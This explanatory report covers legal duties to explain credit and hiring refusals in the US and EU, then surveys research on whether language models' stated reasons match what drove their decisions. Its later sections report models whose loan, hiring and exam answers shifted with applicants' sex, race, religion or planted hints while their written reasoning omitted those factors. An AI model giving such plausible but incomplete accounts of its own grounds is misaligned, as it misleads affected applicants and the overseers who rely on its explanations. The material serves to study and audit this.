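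The notice doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address too briefly. But the lender can't list only the factors that lowered her credit score with an outside agency, because those explain the score and not the refusal.

The commentary also allows several methods of choosing which reasons to list. In one, the lender lists the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. In another, it uses the average for all applicants. For example, the bank with the list of postcodes refused an applicant who had lost 30 points for her postcode and 20 for two missed payments. Suppose that half of the people who score exactly 60, the pass mark, live in a listed postcode and have missed one payment, while the other half live elsewhere and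 have missed four. On average they lose 15 points for postcode and 25 for missed payments. The applicant did worse than this average only on postcode, so the notice would list only her postcode. If all applicants lose an average of 6 points for postcode and 5 for missed payments, she did worse on both, and the notice could list both. The notice couldn't list her debts under either method, because the program doesn't score them.

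If the program refused the application, the stated reasons have to come from the program. If a person refused it, they have to come from what that person actually reviewed. If the score fell in a grey area and a person then decided, the notice must draw on both the program's scoring and the person's review. A loan officer who reads the file afterwards can't supply the reasons. A bank could therefore use something like Muralidharan and Savulescu's companion program to help its officers decide, but it couldn't send an applicant the companion's argument as the reason for a refusal that rested on something else.

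The surrogate-based answer in the example breaks these rules twice. It cites time in the job, which the program doesn't score, and it leaves out sex, which was a principal reason. The surrogate's fidelity doesn't change this. If the lender had cited only her income, everything in the notice would have been true, but it would still have been unlawful. To comply, the lender would have to list her sex and so admit to discrimination, or change its program.

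The result is less certain if sex has a small effect. The commentary doesn't define "principal", and it suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. If sex was the ninth most important of 40 factors, the lender could probably leave it out of the notice. The refusal itself could still be unlawful, because the Act's ban on discrimination isn't limited to principal reasons.

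A lender might defend a faulty notice by arguing that it believed its surrogate. Regulation B excuses a faulty notice that results from an inadvertent error, which means a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that happened despite reasonable precautions. If a surrogate works as designed but gives the wrong factor, the mistake doesn't fit that description well, particularly if the lender never checked the surrogate against the program.

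### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB once applied these rules directly to machine learning. Its *Circular 2022-03* (2022) rejected the defence that a lender's technology is too complicated or opaque for the lender to understand. According to a note at the end, lenders using explanations produced after the fact, such as surrogates, had to be able to validate their accuracy, because such explanations only approximate the model. The CFPB thought such validation might be impossible for some models. A second circular, from 2023, warned lenders not to tick reasons on the regulation's sample forms unless those were their real reasons.

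The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and did not specifically criticize either circular. But it also said it would reduce its enforcement to what the law requires of it and would not prioritize action against companies that depart from withdrawn guidance.

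The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues that lawyers can still use the circulars' reasoning in court because the withdrawal didn't change the statute, the regulation or the official commentary (NCLC, 2025). Appendix C of Regulation B still contains the 2023 circular's warning about sample forms. According to the copy at CustomsMobile, a lender that used none of the listed factors can't comply by ticking the closest one. If it considers only references from banks, for example, it should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". A reason taken from a surrogate model often has the same problem, because it is close to the factor the lender used but not the same.

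A larger change followed on 22 April 2026 with a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Under that test, a lender could break the law without intending harm if a neutral-looking practice harmed one group more than another and the lender could not adequately justify it. The new commentary still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies, but only if they are designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disfavouring a protected group, according to the wording quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently by sex or race.

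If the program really had used time in the job and not sex, the notice would be truthful. Under the old regulation, the applicant could have complained that the criterion excluded more women than men, and the lender might have had to justify it. Now she would have to show that the lender chose or applied the criterion in order to disadvantage women. She couldn't learn the lender's purpose from even a perfectly faithful explanation of the program, which would cover what the program used but not why the lender built it that way.

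The new rule may not last. Two housing and community groups and two companies that help lenders measure discrimination sued on 27 May 2026 in Washington, D.C. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward Under Lengthy Summary* reports that the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027 and that the loser will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Home buyers may also be able to sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court accepted claims based on discriminatory effects under that law in 2015.

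### Pretext in employment cases

American employers generally don't have to give a rejected candidate a reason, but giving a false one can help the candidate win a lawsuit. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Few employers admit to discriminating, so the Supreme Court set out an order of proof in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). After McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, he joined protests against its treatment of Black workers, including one in which drivers blocked the roads to its plant. When he later applied for an advertised mechanic's job, the company turned him down and cited the protests.

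A case of this kind has three steps:

1. The candidate shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she applied for an open job and was qualified for it, and that the employer rejected her and went on looking for people with similar qualifications.
2. The employer offers a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, with some evidence for it. Under *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), it doesn't have to persuade the court that this was its real reason.
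3. The candidate tries to show that the reason is a pretext, meaning that it was not the real one and that the employer was hiding discrimination.

Nobody doubted that an employer could refuse to hire someone who had blocked its roads. But the Court held that Green must have a chance to show that blocking the roads was not the company's real reason for rejecting him, for instance with evidence that it had kept or rehired white workers who had committed comparably serious acts against it. A plausible reason therefore fails if the employer did not act on it.

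An employee who shows that an employer's stated reason is false can still lose. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the reasons an employer gave for dismissing a Black supervisor but was not convinced that the real reason was race. The Supreme Court held that he could rule for the employer. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from a false reason together with the evidence from the first step, without further proof.

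The Court has also dealt with good reasons discovered after a decision. Christine McKennon sued a Nashville newspaper for firing her because of her age. During the case she admitted that she had copied confidential papers, and the newspaper replied that it would have fired her for that anyway. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the justices held unanimously that the later discovery couldn't defeat her claim, because the newspaper could not have acted on something it didn't know, though the discovery did reduce what she could recover. A loan officer who finds debts in a file after the program has refused the applicant is in much the same position as the newspaper.

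Title VII makes a similar compromise when a decision has several grounds. An employer breaks the law if sex was a motivating factor, even if it had other reasons. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the candidate can't get damages or the job. A court can still declare the decision unlawful and order the employer to stop considering sex. This limit on remedies partly fits the view that an applicant who had no chance lost nothing she was entitled to.

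A candidate doesn't need to prove pretext if she can show that the employer openly based its decision on sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made women pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted that difference in lifespan but still held the higher contributions unlawful, because many individual women don't outlive the average man. A program with a higher threshold for women would be hard to defend for the same reason, even if its predictions were accurate.

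If an employer rejected someone using a program like the lender's and gave a surrogate's reason, the main difficulty in challenging that reason as a pretext would be that pretext usually suggests a lie. Many American courts accept a reason that the employer honestly believed, even if it was mistaken, so an employer that trusted its surrogate could try this defence. It ought to fail, because the employer's belief about how the program works did not cause the program's decision, but the point is far from settled. Courts often use the same order of proof in credit cases, though a federal appeals court declined to apply it in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998), partly because loan applicants don't compete for a single place as job candidates do.

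### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions made by a machine alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects, but it allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case, because the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in its non-binding preamble.

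On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what a company must disclose about an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too weak. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given meaningful information about the logic of its assessment, or at least had not adequately explained why it couldn't. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna referred the question of what the company had to disclose to the Court of Justice.

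The Court held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be clear enough for the customer to understand which personal data the company used and how it used them. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. National law can't set a general rule refusing access whenever trade secrets are at risk.

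The lender's answer in the example probably doesn't meet the "actually applied" standard, because it told the woman about data the program didn't use and concealed that the program used her sex. Since she is entitled to know which of her data the program used, the lender probably can't leave sex out even if it had only a small effect. The GDPR seems stricter than Regulation B in that respect, but it is weaker in another, because the American lender has to notify her within 30 days of a complete application, while in Europe she has to know that she can ask.

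Less obvious omissions are harder to judge. The Court can't have meant to forbid simplification, since it rejected the bare algorithm as unintelligible, but it didn't set a standard for how accurate a simplified explanation must be. A surrogate that identified the right data but only approximated how the model combines them might be acceptable. The Court also didn't decide which alternative results a company has to report. If the lender told the woman how much more income she needed and disclosed somewhere that it used her sex, but not that it would have approved a man with her income, she could argue that it hadn't explained how it used her sex.

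The rules are less certain to apply when a person is involved in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21, 2023), the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee sign off on whatever the computer recommends. But if the employee really reconsiders each application, these particular rights probably don't apply.

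None of this, including the Court's judgment, obliges the lender to show that its ground was acceptable. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) rejects narrow readings of the right to explanation in credit scoring and argues that the right should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. This proposal is attractive because the applicant would get both, and the justification would have to fit the technical account.

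### Article 86 and the postponed rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person or organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human has the final say. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision significantly affects someone and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Whoever made the decision must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

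A false account is hardly a meaningful explanation, so the lender's answer would probably fail here too. But the Act doesn't define "main elements", and a lender could argue that the banker's own reasons were the main elements and the program's output was only advice. The Court of Justice has not yet decided how much of the program's reasoning she would have to reveal.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. For consumer loans, the revised Consumer Credit Directive will often provide one. From 20 November 2026, it entitles people to a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, even if a person also takes part in the assessment. Article 86 may therefore matter more for decisions about jobs than for decisions about loans.

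It's doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the original Act, this right and the main duties on Annex III systems were both due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the Omnibus delayed the first three sections of Chapter III and didn't amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. If the final law has the same scope, the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its program isn't legally a high-risk system until December 2027. That argument is serious, but the better reading is perhaps that the right applies now, since Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

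Even on that reading, the delay causes a practical problem. The organisation that uses a system owes the explanation, but it may have bought the system from another company. The seller's duty to supply information that helps explain the system's output is among the postponed provisions. A bank might therefore have to explain a program that its supplier has told it almost nothing about, and it would be tempted to use a surrogate as a substitute.

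### Who could prove it

In the United States, the woman starts with a letter that gives two ordinary reasons and no cause for suspicion. She might learn more if a man with the same income told her the lender had approved him. Otherwise she would probably have to sue and persuade a court to order the lender to hand over its program, so that an expert could rerun her application as a man's. Regulation B requires lenders to keep consumer applications and the information they used to evaluate them for 25 months. It is less clear whether this includes a working copy of the program.

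Statistics by sex would be hard to get for most loans because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's sex, although they must collect it for home loans. A program that uses sex may therefore infer it from something else, such as first names, and an auditor might have to do the same. A separate CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. Regulators can demand a program and its records without waiting for an applicant to sue, but the CFPB is enforcing less and leaving more to other federal agencies and the states.

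A European applicant can complain to a data protection authority for free, and the authority can order the lender to disclose how its program works. She can also sue for sex discrimination. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which relies on a forbidden characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group. The lender's higher threshold for women is direct discrimination, and accurate statistics probably wouldn't excuse it. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices based on such statistics.

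If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the lender has to prove that there was none. Refusing to give information can also count against the lender. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a company twice rejected a software developer without interviewing her or giving a reason. The Court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a judge could take into account the company's refusal to give any information. Until somebody checks the surrogate, a lender that sends a plausible one may therefore be in a better position than a lender that sends nothing.

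The lender would then need better evidence than the surrogate to defend itself. In a paper that El-Sharif (2022) summarises in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post‐hoc explainability methods*, he and two colleagues conclude that such methods can't reliably show that there was no discrimination. The methods can give unstable results and aren't designed to compare outcomes between groups. To meet its burden, the lender would have to produce its actual decisions and the program that made them, and these would show the two income thresholds.

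## When language models give reasons for their own answers

A lender that makes its decisions with a large language model, a program that generates text, can ask the model to write out its reasons for each decision instead of using a surrogate. The model generates these reasons in the same way as everything else it writes, and there is no guarantee that they match what the decision was based on.

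Researchers test such reasons much as auditors test other black boxes, by changing one factor in the question and checking whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons mention that factor. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, and the other was a 26-year-old woman who liked helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the younger candidate 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, 30% of the time.

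Many of these answers were clearly based on sex, but sex never appeared as a reason in the explanations. Skills or traits appeared in more than 80% of them and age in more than 60%. In one explanation, the reason for preferring the younger woman was her problem-solving, while in another, the reason for preferring the older woman was her life experience. Either would be a decent reason if the model had used it consistently.

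The nurse example follows an earlier study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In their social-bias task, a model is given a description of two people who differ in something like race, sex or wealth, and a question that the description can't settle, such as which of them is incompetent. Turpin and colleagues added weak evidence about what each person was doing, so that a model could justify either answer. They found that models gave stereotyped answers and justified them with this evidence, without mentioning the stereotype.

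Matton and colleagues tried 30 of these questions on three models and found that the hidden reason isn't always prejudice. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. GPT-4o nearly always declined to say which was incompetent, on the grounds that the description was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the details about the men's wealth, it often picked the man who had asked for help, although the description was no clearer. The researchers attribute this to safety training that steers models away from judging people by social group. That is a respectable reason, but the model didn't mention it in its explanations.

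They also gave each model a faithfulness score, the correlation between how much each factor shifted the answers and how often the explanations cited it. Like fidelity, this score can be high even when an explanation leaves out the reason that matters most to the reader. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, but only 2% of its explanations cited the men's wealth, which affected its answers about three-quarters as much as their behavior did.

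### How often models mention a hint

Reasoning models are language models that developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether this reasoning mentions what influenced the answer, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice exam questions, for example a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. They then calculated

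mention rate = (answers the hint changed, where the reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers the hint changed).

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A hint is a clean test because the researchers know exactly what they added, although it isn't a sensitive feature.

### Hiring and lending

Tests with applicants' names come much closer to the surrogate that leaves out race. The method is older than language models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts a well-known 2004 experiment in which employers responded 50% more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names.

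Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real IT résumés and asked models whether to interview each candidate. They always told the models not to discriminate. This instruction worked when the prompt gave only a bare description of the task, and race and sex made almost no difference. When they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

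The researchers searched the models' written reasons for mentions of race or gender, using keywords and GPT-4o, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote out its reasoning in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés depended on the name on the résumé, but its written reasoning never mentioned this. With 63 cases, the true rate of mentions could still be about 5%, though that would be very low.

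Removing names wouldn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. Several models favoured the candidates linked to historically Black colleges. A college can signal things other than race, so the researchers looked for a pattern in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people in a separate set of texts. When they neutralised that pattern, most of the preference disappeared. This is good evidence that the models were using the college as a proxy for race, and the models' stated reasons could not have provided it.

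Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that influence a model's decisions but are missing from its stated reasons. One language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. It then writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and the model under test decides on both. The software reports a factor if changing it shifts decisions significantly and the model under test mentions it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. As a check, the researchers told a model to use certain factors secretly, and the software found 85% of them.

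The researchers tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. In hiring, sex and race each affected the answers of five models, mostly by 3 to 5 points. The table shows the results for 2,500 invented loan applications.

| Change that raised approvals | Models affected | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5–2.8 |
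| Majority to minority race or ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0–6.0 |
| Majority to minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Weaker to better English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1–4.8 |
| Informal to formal writing | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3–4.4 |

These effects are small, and for about a third of the reported effects the 95% confidence interval includes zero. But every reported effect of sex favoured women, and every reported effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found the same preference for women in five models that read Japanese résumés. Other kinds of system can have the opposite bias. *Linguistic Triggers* cites an audit in which software that retrieves résumés by the similarity of their text to a job advertisement favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. The direction of the bias matters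 little when judging stated reasons, because a model that turns down a white man for his race and sex but cites only his experience has also given a false account.

One pair of loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4 closely resembles a surrogate's rationalization. The two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model refused one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who read only one of the replies would probably find it reasonable.

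A single pair is weak evidence, however, because a borderline decision can flip for trivial reasons. Religion changed the outcome of a net 93 or so applications out of 2,500. The reported significance level implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 towards the applicant from the minority religion and 130 the other way. Chance or incidental wording probably caused many of these flips, and in those cases an explanation that doesn't mention religion isn't missing anything. The overall shift shows that religion was a ground for some decisions, but it doesn't show which ones.

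The test can also miss unequal treatment when the decision stays the same. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of two equally qualified candidates whom a model rejects. One learns what gap to fill before applying again, and the other learns only that she doesn't meet the requirements.

### Whether newer models are more open

Some newer models mention hints far more often. Young gave the same types of hint as Anthropic to 12 models that anyone can run, and the mention rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate is well above the one Anthropic found for the older DeepSeek-R1. But what counts as a mention is partly a matter of judgment, and when Young classified the same answers in three ways, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

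Young also found that the hint appeared much more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, at about 87.5% versus 28.6% by a keyword count. If a lender passed on only the final answer, an applicant would miss most of the improvement.

Smaller models still do badly. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) report in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* mention rates of 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12% for Gemma 4 12B, though they counted a mention only if the model gave the hint as support for its answer. When they told the models to ignore the user's opinion, the rates fell to 1.9% and zero. The instruction seems to have made the models less likely to cite the hint even when it still changed their answers. Instructions not to discriminate might have a similar effect, which could help explain why Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race.

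Progress is less evident on sensitive features. On 100 questions from the social-bias task, three recent models had faithfulness scores between 0.62 and 0.78. The older models that Matton and colleagues tested scored between 0.56 and 0.75, but the two studies measured the effects of factors differently and the margins of error are wide. Luo and colleagues also used another model to predict how each model would answer an altered question. Giving that model the explanation as well as the original answer eliminated only 1% to 10% of its errors.

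Training a model to reason may not be enough to make its stated reasons faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints more often than ordinary models do, but cautioned that this doesn't make them highly faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with a similar ordinary one on loans and found the same number of unstated grounds in both.

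Grok 4.1 Fast, made by xAI, was the most open model in their study. It mentioned race in 67.5% of its replies in one test where GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour because it added diversity. In loans, it tended to mention the applicant's background and call it irrelevant. The software often treated these remarks as open use of race, but if race did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant is more misleading than not mentioning it. The commercial models in this study all date from 2025, so the results don't show how their successors behave.

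### When the reasons shape the answer

A language model that reasons before answering generates its answer from both the question and that reasoning, so the reasoning can be one of the grounds for the answer. A surrogate differs because it describes a black box from outside, and rewriting it never changes the black box's decisions. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, three models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, but the difference disappeared when they had to reason first. It returned when the researchers told them to be highly selective.

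Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested this directly on three small models. They took cases where a hint had changed the model's answer but the reasoning didn't mention the hint, and replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. In further analysis, they found that part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning even when it never mentioned the hint.

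The same thing can happen with names. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes nearly a million résumé summaries that language models wrote for candidates with different names. The names affected how favourably the summaries framed the candidates, and the framing then made hiring decisions less stable. This resembles the manager who thought a candidate sounded rude because she disliked his accent. A model might refuse an applicant because it has described her debts as too heavy. The debts are then a real ground for the refusal, but the model might have described the same debts more favourably if she had a different name.

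Zaman and Srivastava argue that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can report everything that influenced an answer. When they sampled repeatedly from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned a professor's suggestion was close to 90%. The chance stayed below half for the other two models, and extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in the question's formatting. They are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But an applicant gets only one reply, and if she wants to know whether her race counted, a reply that leaves out its influence misleads her just as a surrogate model that omits race would.

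Unlike a surrogate, a language model can also decide again using only the reasons it gave. Luo and colleagues have a second model list the factors in a question, delete those that the first model's explanation didn't credit, and put the shortened question to the first model afresh. In the nurse example, this would delete the candidates' sexes. On the social-bias task, the method cut the number of influential but unmentioned factors from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. It didn't reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which credited different factors each time it answered. The method also keeps any factor the model credits, so if a model credits a candidate's college, the college remains in the question and can still act as a proxy for her race.
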